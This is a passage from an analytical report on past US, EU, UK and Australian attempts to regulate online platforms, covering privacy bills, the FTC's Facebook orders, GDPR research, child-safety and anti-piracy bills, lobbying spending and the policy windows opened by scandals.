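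A bill also made progress after the attacks. Senator Ernest Hollings, a South Carolina Democrat, introduced the *Online Personal Privacy Act* (2002) that April. Websites would have needed people's advance consent (opt-in) to collect sensitive data such as race or income. For other data, they would have had to let people refuse (opt-out). People could also have asked to see their data and sued over violations. The Commerce Committee approved the bill by 15 votes to 8 (Datamation, *Controversial Online Privacy Bill Advances In Senate*). The computer industry association CCIA (2002) opposed it, partly because it would have allowed class action lawsuits. Gaudin (2002) explained in *Online Privacy Bill Stalls In Senate* that the full Senate still had not voted by September because it was busy with 13 spending bills, the coming elections and homeland security. The bill died when that Congress ended.

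The attacks probably left the Senate less time for the bill, but it would have struggled anyway because Republicans controlled the House and the FTC's chairman no longer wanted a privacy law.

The Hollings bill contained an early form of the missed-window claim. One of its findings was that privacy standards would cost less in 2002 than once the internet had become a bigger part of everyday life. But the bill would also have overridden state laws on internet privacy, so if Congress had passed it, California probably couldn't have adopted its broad privacy law in 2018.

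### Do Not Track and the bills of 2011 to 2015

The FTC returned to the subject with a staff report in December 2010 and a final report in March 2012. It asked Congress to consider a general privacy law and, in the meantime, urged companies to collect less data, explain their practices better and honour a browser setting called Do Not Track.

A browser with Do Not Track switched on adds a short signal to every request it sends to a website. The signal means that the user doesn't want the site, or any advertising companies with code on it, to follow them from one site to another. It works only if the companies obey it, because it doesn't block anything. Jon Leibowitz, then the FTC's chairman, was confident that people would have an effective system by the end of 2012, because companies knew that lawmakers might otherwise step in. Commissioner Thomas Rosch voted against the report, partly because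 important questions about Do Not Track were still open.

Rosch was right about that. Advertisers were willing to stop targeting ads at people who sent the Do Not Track signal but wanted to keep collecting some of their data, while privacy groups wanted the collection to stop. In mid-2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default, and advertisers said they would ignore a signal that users had not chosen themselves. The group writing a technical standard for the signal closed in 2019, when most large companies still ignored it. Senator Jay Rockefeller had introduced a bill in 2011 to make companies obey the signal, but the Senate never voted on the bill.

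John Kerry, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, introduced a broader bill in April 2011. Their Commercial Privacy Bill of Rights would have let people opt out of data collection and required opt-in consent for sensitive data. According to the National Law Review, companies that broke the rules would have paid up to $16,500 a day, with a total cap of $3 million. Facebook's 2011 revenue was $3.7 billion, or about $3 million every seven hours.

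In *Senators Kerry and McCain introduce Internet Privacy Legislation* (2011), EPIC objected that the Kerry-McCain bill did not let people sue, overrode better state laws and exempted companies in approved self-regulatory programmes from important requirements. Several other consumer groups withheld their support and called for Do Not Track legislation, according to *Nice try, but no cigar yet* (2011). The bill never left the Senate Commerce Committee.

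The White House published its own Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights in February 2012. The most ambitious of its seven principles was respect for context, meaning that companies should use data only in ways that fit the reason people had provided it. The Obama administration asked Congress to turn the principles into law and invited companies and campaigners to negotiate voluntary codes in the meantime. It didn't publish a draft law until February 2015, a month after Republicans took control of both houses of Congress. The draft would have let a company use data in unexpected ways if it assessed the risks and gave people extra notice and control. It would have capped fines at $25 million. Consumer groups called the draft too weak, industry groups called it too vague, and nobody in Congress introduced it.

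### The settlement with Facebook

The FTC meanwhile used the power it already had, and in November 2011 it accused Facebook of repeatedly deceiving users. For example, Facebook told users that they could limit information to their friends, but apps that those friends installed could read it too. Facebook settled and paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. In the 20-year settlement, Facebook agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices, to get users' express consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed, and to pay for an independent audit every two years.

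The settlement didn't forbid Facebook from giving apps data about users' friends. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, offered Facebook users a personality quiz app, which about 270,000 people installed. The app also collected data about their friends, reaching up to about 320 times as many people, and Kogan passed the data to Cambridge Analytica. In 2017 PwC, the accounting firm Facebook paid to do the audits, reported that Facebook's privacy controls were working, although Facebook had known about Kogan's transfer since December 2015.

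The FTC reopened its investigation in 2018 after newspapers described what had happened. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue. It also agreed to set up a privacy committee on its board, review new products for privacy risks, and have Zuckerberg personally certify compliance. The two commissioners who voted against the deal objected that it didn't change Facebook's business model or limit what data it could collect. But the penalty was far larger than the Kerry-McCain bill or the White House draft would have allowed, because the FTC could seek a separate fine for each violation of its earlier order.

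The FTC and Meta disagree about who can change their settlement. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating it and proposed barring the company from making money from the data of users under 18. Meta replied that only the court that approved the settlement in 2020 could change it. Its lawyer was still arguing this before a federal judge in November 2026 (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

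New Mexico's judgment over the same scandal is five times as large as the FTC's penalty. According to *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling* (Smalley, 2026), a jury found 43 million violations of the state's consumer law, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. The judge cut the total from $220 billion to $25 billion and added 15 per cent interest a year until Meta pays.

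### What Europe's law changed

The GDPR is much stricter than any of the American bills. Companies need a lawful reason, such as consent, to use personal data, and regulators can fine them up to 4 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. The law is an imperfect natural experiment because it took effect across the whole EU at once and many companies also changed their practices in other countries, so researchers have trouble finding an unaffected group for comparison.

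The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside technology vendors, such as advertising and analytics firms, had code on each. Shortly after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 per cent.

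Concentration can rise in this way even if the largest company gains no customers. The usual index is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares. If one vendor serves 50 websites, another 30 and a third 20, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 3,800. If the smallest vendor then loses half its customers and nobody else gains any, the shares become about 56, 33 and 11 per cent and the index rises 14 per cent, to about 4,320. In the real data, most of the rise had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, the category that regulators watched most closely.

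Rebecca Janssen and three other economists studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave the store and cut the number of new apps by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, so their disappearance matters less than the loss of new ones. Nobody can tell which new apps will become popular, so when developers release half as many, users lose some that would have. For this reason, Janssen and her colleagues estimated that the law would reduce the value people get from apps by about a third in the long run. The estimate depends on their model of the market. They also relied largely on comparing the store before and after the law took effect, when Google was also tightening its own rules for apps.

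Other studies found that companies did collect and keep less. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found that a company that tracks visitors to travel websites could observe 12.5 per cent fewer people after the law. It could follow the remaining visitors for longer, which made them more valuable to advertisers. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26 per cent less data in the cloud than similar American ones. In a 2022 review of this research, Johnson concluded that most studies had found harm to companies, while the benefits to consumers were harder to measure.

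The law had less effect on Facebook. From 2018 the company claimed that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalised ads without asking for consent. Irish regulators rejected that argument in January 2023, and Meta introduced a paid version without ads that November. The law was strict, but it took more than five years to affect Facebook's central practice.

### Apple's tracking prompt

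Apple changed Facebook's business faster than European regulators did. Since April 2021, any iPhone app that wants to track people across other companies' apps and websites has had to ask their permission through a standard prompt. Estimates vary, but most people refuse. Meta said the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022, twice the FTC's penalty. Its revenue fell by 1 per cent that year, its first annual fall, though TikTok and a weak economy also contributed. In 2023 revenue grew by 16 per cent as Meta learned to target ads with less outside data.

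Smaller companies had more trouble adapting. Aridor and colleagues found that revenue at online shops that depended heavily on Meta's ads fell by more than a third relative to shops that depended on them less. Apple's rule also left its own advertising business in a stronger position, and in 2025 the French competition authority fined Apple €150 million over how it introduced the prompt.

Apple's results suggest that asking for consent can work if the company that wants the data doesn't design the question, but on European websites that company usually designs it. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent boxes on popular British websites in 2020 and found that only about 12 per cent met the minimum legal requirements. In their experiment, removing the refuse button from the first page raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points.

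### Would the American bills have helped?

Most of the American proposals relied on telling people about data collection and letting them refuse. Facebook already did both to some extent. In 2014 a user could read in its policies that friends' apps might see her data, and she could turn this off in a menu that few people opened. The opt-out rule in the Kerry-McCain bill would probably have allowed this. The Hollings bill would have let her sue Facebook for sharing her sensitive data without consent, but Facebook could have obtained her consent with a box on its sign-up page.

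Britain is the best test, because it had a general privacy law throughout this period. Cambridge Analytica was a British company, and Kogan worked at a British university. The law didn't prevent what they did, and in 2018 the British regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the most the old law allowed. In 2011 the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems complained to the Irish regulator about apps' access to friends' data. The regulator audited Facebook, but apps kept most of that access until Facebook itself began to withdraw it in 2014.

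The FTC could have done more good by adding one term to its settlement with Facebook. In 2011 it had identified the problem that apps could collect data about their users' friends. If Facebook had agreed to stop giving apps that data when the settlement became final in 2012, Kogan could have collected information only about people who installed his quiz. Facebook might have refused, since it was trying to attract app developers, and the FTC would then have had to go to court.

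A binding Do Not Track rule would also have been better targeted than the general bills, because people could have refused tracking on all websites with a single setting. If they had to find that setting themselves, the rule would have reached fewer people than Apple's prompt. In a 2018 survey by the search engine DuckDuckGo, roughly a quarter of American adults said they had turned on Do Not Track. Like Apple's prompt, the rule would not have stopped Facebook from using data about what people did on Facebook itself.

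| Option | Liveness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make the FTC's four principles compulsory (2000) | Formally proposed but never decided | Small |
| Pass the Hollings bill (2002) | Formally proposed but never decided, after a committee approved it | Small |
| Pass the Kerry-McCain bill (2011) | Formally proposed but never decided | Small |
| Make companies obey Do Not Track (2011) | Formally proposed but never decided | Modest |
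| Put Facebook under a 20-year order | Adopted in 2012 | Small |
| Stop Facebook from giving apps friends' data (2012) | Only discussed | Modest |
| Pass the White House draft (2015) | Formally proposed but never decided | Small |

Congress can still pass a general law, and its more recent drafts are better. In July 2022 a House committee voted 53 to 2 for a bill that would have limited companies to the data they reasonably needed to provide their services, even if people clicked to accept more. It never reached the full House, partly because Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, worried that it would override stronger protections in her state. Hollings would not have faced that objection in 2002, when no state had a comprehensive privacy law. About 20 states have one now, so any federal bill must either override those laws or leave companies with different rules in different states.

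## The bills that came closest to passing: child safety and copyright

No general privacy bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate between 2005 and 2015, but other internet bills had plenty of support. In 2006 the House voted 410 to 15 to restrict social networks in schools and libraries, and in 2011 a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill to block websites that offered pirated films and music. These bills are the best guide to what Congress would have done if it had acted earlier. They targeted sexual predators and piracy, not the compulsive use, data collection and market power that people mostly regret today.

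### Blocking social networks in schools

Michael Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced the Deleting Online Predators Act (DOPA) in May 2006, when MySpace had about 90 million users. He wanted to stop adults from using social networks to find children to abuse. The bill would have required schools that received E-rate, a federal subsidy for internet access, to block commercial social networks and chat rooms except for supervised educational use. Libraries that received the subsidy would have had to block them for minors who lacked a parent's permission.

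The FCC would have had 120 days to define a social network, taking into account whether a site let people create profiles, keep journals and communicate. The American Library Association warned that such a loose definition would block many useful sites, and that children without internet access at home would lose the most.

House leaders brought the bill to the floor without a committee vote, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Approves Online Predators Bill* (2006). Some members expected little of it, as the debate printed in the Congressional Record's *Deleting Online Predators Act of 2006* (2006) shows. Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat, said that 38 witnesses had testified at six hearings and none had mentioned exploitation as a problem in schools or libraries. Jay Inslee, a former prosecutor from Washington state, said the bill "would not save one single child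 one single time" and wanted more money for detectives instead. Mark Kirk, an Illinois Republican, answered with a case in which two teachers allegedly used school computers to arrange to abuse students, though blocking students' access to MySpace would have done little to stop the teachers. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the bypassed committee, called the bill a "political placebo" but said he would reluctantly vote for it.

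Supporters repeatedly cited a finding that one in five children had received a sexual approach online. Schrock and boyd's *Online Threats to Youth* (2008) noted that the surveys' definition of "solicitation" included flirting and sexual harassment. Between 43 and 63 per cent of the people responsible were other minors, and the children knew only 1 to 9 per cent to be over 25. If each solicited child had heard from one person, fewer than 2 in 100 children would have heard from someone they knew to be over 25 (0.20 × 0.09 = 0.018). Some adults will have lied about their age, so the true share was probably higher, but the one-in-five figure still gave Congress a misleading picture of the danger. Researchers told Congress so at a briefing in May 2007 (Pew Research Center, *Briefing Panelists Debunk Online Safety Myths*, 2007), nine months after the House had voted.

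Librarians, school officials and website operators took their objections to the Senate, according to Network Computing's *Social Network Sites, Blogs, Wikis Fret Over Proposed Regulation* (2006). The Senate never voted on DOPA, and in 2008 Congress instead required subsidised schools to teach students about safe behaviour on social networks, which was closer to what the librarians had wanted.

### The MySpace agreement and age checks

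State attorneys general pressured the companies directly. Their January 2008 agreement with MySpace included private profiles for 16- and 17-year-olds and dozens of other changes, listed in the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Joint Statement on Key Principles of Social Networking Safety* (2008). For example, adults could not add a user under 16 as a friend without knowing the child's last name or email address, and MySpace had to tell people within 72 hours how it had handled their complaints. None of the changes limited how long children spent on the site.

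The attorneys general also wanted MySpace to verify users' ages. MySpace agreed to organise a task force to look for ways to do this, and Harvard's Berkman Center ran it. The Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (2008) concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats to minors. The task force's technical advisers reviewed 40 proposed products, but the task force declined to endorse any of them.

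Age checks had a basic flaw as a defence against predators because companies verified people against public records, which cover adults much better than children. A site could use these records to keep children out of an adults-only service, but not to confirm that someone claiming to be 14 was 14. An adult who wanted to meet children could claim to be a child and skip the check. Technology Liberation Front's *Internet Safety Technical Task Force Releases Final Report* (2009), a post by a task force member who opposed compulsory checks, quotes the task force's explanation of this problem.

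Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, said the task force had "downplayed the predator threat" and used outdated research, according to Scientific American's *Social networking pedophilia*. The article also noted that many members were companies that would have had to pay for the technology. Aristotle, a member that sold age checks and so had the opposite interest, made the most specific complaint. In the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's *Statements from Members of the Task Force* (2008), it objected that most of the research predated social networks and that nobody had asked MySpace for its data on the more than 50,000 convicted sex offenders it had found among its users. This was a serious gap, and the task force itself called for more research on offenders. The gap left the danger uncertain, but it didn't make age checks any more effective.

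### Updating the children's privacy rule

The FTC had more success with children's data. The 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) required websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13, and directed the FTC to write the detailed rule. The FTC began reviewing its rule in 2010, proposed changes in two rounds, and adopted final changes in December 2012 that took effect in July 2013.

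The original rule mainly covered details such as names and addresses. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013) added location data and persistent identifiers, such as the codes in cookies that let a company recognise the same user across websites. It also made children's sites responsible for outside advertising networks and plug-ins that collected data from their visitors. Three commissioners voted in favour and one abstained. Maureen Ohlhausen voted against because she thought the FTC had no authority over sites that neither collected the data nor had access to it, according to the FTC (2012).

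The rule had a large gap because a site for the general public had to comply only if it actually knew that a user was under 13. Facebook banned younger children, so those who wanted to join gave a false age. In a 2011 survey of 1,007 parents, 55 per cent of 12-year-olds and 32 per cent of 11-year-olds had Facebook accounts (Stanford CIS, 2011). *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011) found that many parents knew about the lie and often helped with it. It concluded that the law had pushed companies towards bans and left parents with less control over their children's data. The FTC couldn't remove the knowledge requirement itself because Congress had written it into the law. A 2011 bill by Edward Markey and Joe Barton would have extended some protection to teenagers, but it never reached a vote.

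Even so, the FTC later used the update against YouTube. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle claims that YouTube had used persistent identifiers to track viewers of children's channels without their parents' consent. YouTube then stopped showing personalised ads on children's videos.

### Blocking pirate websites

The copyright bills targeted foreign websites that offered pirated films and music or sold counterfeit goods, because American courts could rarely reach their owners. Senator Patrick Leahy introduced the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in May 2011, and the Judiciary Committee approved it within weeks. Lamar Smith introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House that October.

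Both bills would have let the attorney general ask a judge for orders against the American companies that such a site depended on. Internet providers would have had to stop translating the site's name into the numerical address that computers use to find it. Search engines would have had to remove links to the site, and payment companies and advertising networks would have had to stop dealing with it.

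The evidence for the size of the problem was weak. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office found that nobody could substantiate three widely quoted government estimates of losses from counterfeiting and piracy. In May 2011 five internet engineers, including Steve Crocker and Paul Vixie, warned that users could get round the blocks by switching to a foreign address service, and that the blocks would conflict with DNSSEC, a security system that detects forged addresses.

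On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English edition for a day to protest the two copyright bills. Google put a black bar over its logo and collected millions of signatures against them. The White House had already objected to parts of the bills. Members of Congress quickly withdrew their support, and on 20 January the Senate's leaders cancelled a vote planned for the following week. On 19 January the Justice Department had shut down Megaupload, a large file-sharing site based in Hong Kong, under existing law.

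British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014. The economist Brett Danaher and colleagues found that people responded to the first order by moving to other pirate sites. After the later, broader orders, affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12 per cent. SOPA's blocks could therefore have reduced piracy somewhat. The bill would also have given Google and Facebook, which could afford lawyers, an advantage over small sites facing the same orders.

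| Option | Liveness | Likely effect on the harm it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Block social networks in schools and libraries | Formally proposed but never decided, after the House passed it in 2006 | Small |
| Make MySpace limit adults' contact with children | Adopted in 2008, by agreement | Small |
| Make social networks check ages | Only discussed by the task force | Small |
| Extend children's privacy rules to tracking | Adopted, in force from 2013 | Modest |
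| Block pirate websites | Formally proposed but never decided, dropped in 2012 | Modest |

### Were the early worries right after all?

Supporters of today's child-safety laws can reply that the attorneys general were ahead of their time. Blumenthal wanted age checks in 2008, as many legislators do now. A 2024 federal task force recommended developing reliable ways to check ages while protecting privacy, according to NTIA's *Next Steps for Policymakers*. In February 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee approved a successor to DOPA that would make subsidised schools block social media on their networks, though its supporters now talk mainly about distraction and mental health.

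The fear of sexual abuse also had a real basis. The University of New Hampshire's *National Childhood Crimes Expert Calls for Increased Evaluation of Protective Strategies* reports a national study in which almost a quarter of girls and about 8 per cent of boys had been sexually abused online while growing up. The research centre behind that study also produced the "one in five" figure, but its researchers found that most offenders were partners, friends or acquaintances of the victims. This fits the task force's account better than the attorneys general's, because checks that separate adults from children do little to prevent abuse by, for example, a 16-year-old boyfriend.

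The case for early age checks is strongest for pornography. In 1998 Congress passed the rule that many legislators now want, a law requiring commercial pornography sites to check ages. The courts blocked it, and in January 2009 the Supreme Court refused to hear the government's last appeal. In 2025 the Court upheld a similar Texas law, and by January 2026, 25 states had such a law in force.

Age checks on social networks in 2008 would have been worse than today's. Thayer (2025), who supports age-check laws, wants app stores to verify ages because Apple and Google already control how people get apps. Apple's store did not open until six months after the MySpace agreement. According to KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), services are only now using age checks widely. Even a good system would have struggled to keep out 12-year-olds whose parents were helping them join Facebook.

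The reply also leaves out the harms that now get the most attention. Public Knowledge's *Weighing in on the Age Verification Debate* blames the worst harms to children on design features that encourage compulsive use or harmful contact. The MySpace agreement addressed contact but not compulsive use, and an age check would have let a 15-year-old use the same endless feed.

### How often early rules were well aimed

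Between 2001 and 2013, American officials adopted each measure below, or a committee or chamber of Congress approved it. A measure passes the strict test if it covered the main practice that people now regret, and the generous test if it addressed a harm that people still complain about.

| Measure | Harm it targeted | Strict test | Generous test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on AOL's video messaging (2001) | One company's dominance of a new service | No | No |
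| Hollings privacy bill (2002) | Collection of personal data | Yes | Yes |
| DOPA (2006) | Predators | No | Yes |
| MySpace agreement (2008) | Predators and harmful content | No | Yes |
| PIPA (2011) | Piracy and counterfeiting | No | No |
| FTC's order on Facebook (2012) | Deception about privacy | No | Yes |
| Children's privacy update (2013) | Tracking of children | Yes | Yes |

Two of the seven measures were well aimed by the strict test, and five by the generous test. A well-aimed measure can still achieve little, as the Hollings bill probably would have.

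The generous count overrates DOPA, which applied to places where no witness had found the problem. The votes are another reason to stay near the lower figure, because the measures most likely to pass were the worst aimed. DOPA won 96 per cent of the votes cast and PIPA had unanimous support in committee, while the Hollings bill passed its committee by 15 to 8 and the children's privacy update had one vote against and one abstention. In 2005 the House had also voted 393 to 4 for a bill against spyware, a problem that later faded from politics. A reasonable range for the chance that an early rule is well aimed is therefore 30 to 50 per cent.

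That estimate is very rough. Even if the seven cases were a random sample, a count of two would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 66 per cent. The cases also come from one country, and people may have different regrets in another ten years. If they came to see the loss of income for musicians and film-makers as the internet's worst effect, PIPA would move to the other column.

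In the earlier worked example, acting early was better than waiting only if the rule had more than a 50 per cent chance of being well aimed, so at these odds the legislature should have waited. When the harm was hard to reverse, the threshold fell to 25 per cent, and acting early was better even at the bottom of the range. The odds may also be better for a rule that an agency can revise. The children's privacy rule began in 2000 as a rule about names and addresses, and the FTC could extend it to tracking 13 years later because Congress had already given the agency that power.

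## What closes a chance to regulate and what reopens it

Few other measures included a power to update them later. Delay could have made the rest harder to adopt because people come to depend on a service, its owner spends more on lobbying, courts build up rulings in its favour, and markets change before a judge can decide a case.

### What made action harder

Dependence on a platform can stop a government from enforcing a law it has already passed. In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump, who credited TikTok with helping him win young voters, kept postponing the deadline until a group of investors agreed to buy the business. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, by Issue One, a campaign group that wants tighter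 rules for the industry, counts this among the lobbyists' successes. The app's 170 million American users probably mattered at least as much as the lobbying.

But size also creates demand for regulation, because people who feel unable to leave an app can still vote for politicians who promise to control it. Technology companies were popular with voters of both parties in 2015. By 2024, 55 per cent of American parents wished that nobody had invented social media, according to a Harris Poll survey cited by Wake Up To Politics.

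Early action doesn't always keep a market open, either. In 1996 Congress rewrote telecommunications law to let telephone and cable companies compete with each other, and the FCC carried it out through more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) concludes that "scale won". Mergers put back together much of the AT&T telephone monopoly that an antitrust case had broken up in the 1980s.

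The claim that money closed the chance to regulate is easier to test, because American companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying. In the table below, the figures for 2005 and 2010 come from Search Engine Land's *Google’s Lobbying Spend Up 1,500% Since 2005* and Adweek's *Does Facebook Need To Spend More On Lobbying?* Those for 2011 and 2012 come from Consumer Watchdog's *Google, Facebook Continue To Flood Washington With Cash For Lobbying Efforts*, The Next Web's *Facebook and Google spent record amounts on lobbying in 2012* (2013) and Internet Association's *Here’s How Big Tech Is Spending Millions In Washington* (2014). Reuters' *Google, Facebook spend big on U.S. lobbying amid policy battles* covers 2017 and 2018, and Issue One covers 2025.

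| Year | Google ($ million) | Facebook ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2008 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 2009 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 2010 | 5.2 | 0.4 |
| 2011 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| 2012 | 16.5 | 3.8 |
| 2014 | 16.8 | 9.3 |
| 2017 | 18.0 | 11.5 |
| 2018 | 21.2 | 12.6 |
| 2019 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| 2020 | 7.5 | 19.7 |
| 2025 | 16.6 | 26.3 |

Google's lobbying figures from 2020 onwards can't be compared with earlier ones. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google ‘Shell Game’ Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* found that Google moved its lobbyists into a subsidiary that year and stopped counting the time its executives spent lobbying. Under the old method, a single week of lobbying by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would have added at least $4.3 million to its 2022 figure. Google says the change brought it into line with other companies, and that the pandemic and a reorganisation also cut its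 spending.

The platforms mostly began spending heavily on politics after the authorities began investigating them. Google hired 12 lobbying firms within days of the news that the FTC was investigating it in 2011. MapLight, which tracks money in politics, describes this as the usual pattern among technology companies. In 2009 Google spent about a seventh as much on lobbying as the oil company ExxonMobil, by Consumer Watchdog's figures, and Facebook had only just hired its first federal lobbyist. So lobbying by the platforms can't explain why Congress passed no general privacy law in the 2000s. It better explains what happened later. *Big Tech, Big Cash*, a 2021 report by the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 94 per cent of the members of the four committees that handle privacy and antitrust had received money from the largest technology companies' political funds or lobbyists, though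 it acknowledges that some of the recipients had also led the toughest investigations of those companies.

Court rulings have closed some options, though not always because of delay. The ruling that did most to protect platforms, in Kenneth Zeran's suit against AOL, came in 1997, before the 2005 to 2015 period. Later decisions made new laws more likely to be struck down. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, treating it as a limit on speech. In 2024 it wrote that platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange posts, though it left open whether that covers an algorithm that only responds to users' behaviour. A law on privacy or feeds passed in 2008 would have faced fewer precedents, but it would still have had to survive later challenges in the same courts.

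Court rulings can also reopen options, as they did for families suing over product design. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive on keeping telephone and internet records, and in 2015 it struck down the agreement that let American companies send Europeans' data to the United States.

Market changes did the most damage to antitrust cases. TikTok's rise, for example, helped Meta defeat the FTC's attempt to undo its purchase of Instagram. But a law can apply without proof of a monopoly. The DMA covers companies above certain size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the European Commission could bring both Meta and ByteDance under it in 2023 without deciding whether TikTok competes with Facebook.

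### Scandals and ready proposals

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments suddenly act on subjects they have ignored for years. Three things develop separately: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood or the people in office change. A problem or a political change can give advocates a chance to join all three, which Kingdon called a policy window, and a law becomes likely if they do so before attention moves on. Advocates need a proposal ready in advance because drafting one can take longer than the public stays interested.

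Each of the three laws that people most often credit to a platform scandal had a proposal behind it before the scandal broke.

| Event | Proposal already under way | Law adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden's disclosures, June 2013 | EU data protection draft, January 2012 | GDPR, April 2016 |
| Cambridge Analytica reports, March 2018 | California ballot initiative, autumn 2017 | California Consumer Privacy Act, June 2018 |
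| Frances Haugen's documents, September 2021 | EU draft on platforms, December 2020 | Digital Services Act, October 2022 |

The evidence is strongest for Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency who revealed that it collected data from American internet companies. Rossi (2018), in *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation*, tracked leading newspapers in the five largest EU countries from January 2012 to March 2014 and found that coverage of internet privacy tripled after the disclosures. Until then, the European Parliament had been weakening the draft regulation under heavy lobbying. Facebook's team in Brussels included Erika Mann, who had spent 15 years as a member of the Parliament and founded a forum where members met internet companies. The day before the first reports on the agency's access to company data, the EU's justice commissioner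 promised only that protection would not fall below the 1995 level.

The Parliament then reversed course and approved a strict text in March 2014. The Commission's draft had capped fines at 2 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, and the final law raised the cap to 4 per cent. Timing and newspaper counts can't prove that Snowden caused the reversal, but the Parliament had been moving the other way before June 2013, which makes the change hard to explain without him. *The MNC‐Coalition Paradox* (Kalyanpur and Newman, 2019) suggests that publicity worked so well because EU institutions worry about seeming to serve foreign companies when the public is watching, and campaigners can use that worry against them.

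The same disclosures had a different result in the United States. In 2015 Congress ended the agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records but left the companies' own data collection alone. No privacy bill was close to passing, and John Kerry, who had sponsored the most prominent one, had left the Senate to become secretary of state.

In California the scandal helped a campaign that already threatened the companies. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, was funding a ballot measure to create a privacy law. Facebook, Google and others had each given $200,000 to oppose it. Facebook stopped opposing it in April 2018, a month after newspapers reported how Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. Mactaggart's campaign handed in more than 600,000 signatures and offered to withdraw the measure if the legislature passed an acceptable law by the 28 June deadline. The legislature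 passed one unanimously that day.

The act's opening findings name Cambridge Analytica, which is unusually direct evidence of the scandal's influence, but the deadline and the threat of a public vote better explain how quickly the act passed. Companies preferred an ordinary law because the legislature could amend it more easily than one adopted by voters. They also spent money to influence state politics. Facebook's lobbying spending in 20 states rose from at least $728,000 in 2015 to about $1.3 million in 2017, according to Sludge (2018). CalMatters' *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) reports that technology interests supplied at least a fifth of the money given to outside groups in California's legislative races in 2026.

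Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had the weakest effect of the three on the law people associate with her, the Digital Services Act. She gave the *Wall Street Journal* and American regulators internal documents, including research on Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and testified to the European Parliament in November 2021. But the Commission's draft already included the Act's main duties for the largest platforms, which were to assess the risks their services create and let outside researchers study them. Her evidence gave supporters a vivid argument and may have helped them resist amendments, but the subject was already on the agenda.

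Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, ran an experiment on how scandal affects opinion. They surveyed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, and later showed some of them news coverage of Cambridge Analytica. In all four countries, those who read it became more supportive of regulating technology companies and thought the issue more important. Much of the change came through anger. The experiment shows how one of Kingdon's conditions arises, but it doesn't show that a law follows. Congress still passed no privacy law after the scandal, and the experiment counts against the explanation that Americans simply care less, since the coverage changed their opinions too.

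### Laws that came late

Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal content and protect children from harmful material, with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Public pressure grew in 2019, when the father of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself after seeing large amounts of self-harm material online, began to speak about her death. The government published its plan that April. The act became law in October 2023, after four prime ministers had worked on it, and its main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Visits to Pornhub from Britain roughly halved within weeks of age checks starting. Downloads of software that hides a user's location jumped at the same time, so part of the drop came from visitors who were no longer counted as British.

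Australia acted much faster. Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, took up the idea of an age limit after his wife read *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's 2024 book blaming smartphones for teenagers' distress. Kingdon listed a policymaker's personal experience among the things that can push a problem onto the agenda. The national parliament passed the law in November 2024, just over a week after the government introduced it. Since 10 December 2025, services including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and their parents face no penalty.

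In January 2026 Australian officials reported that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. This is good evidence that a government can make large companies act against their interests years after they became dominant. It is much weaker evidence of how the age limit affects children, who can watch YouTube without an account, rejoin with a false age or move to an app the limit doesn't cover. It will take longer to learn whether they sleep better or feel happier. Other countries are copying the limit anyway, and the Tech Transparency Project accuses Meta of exporting its American lobbying methods to stop them.

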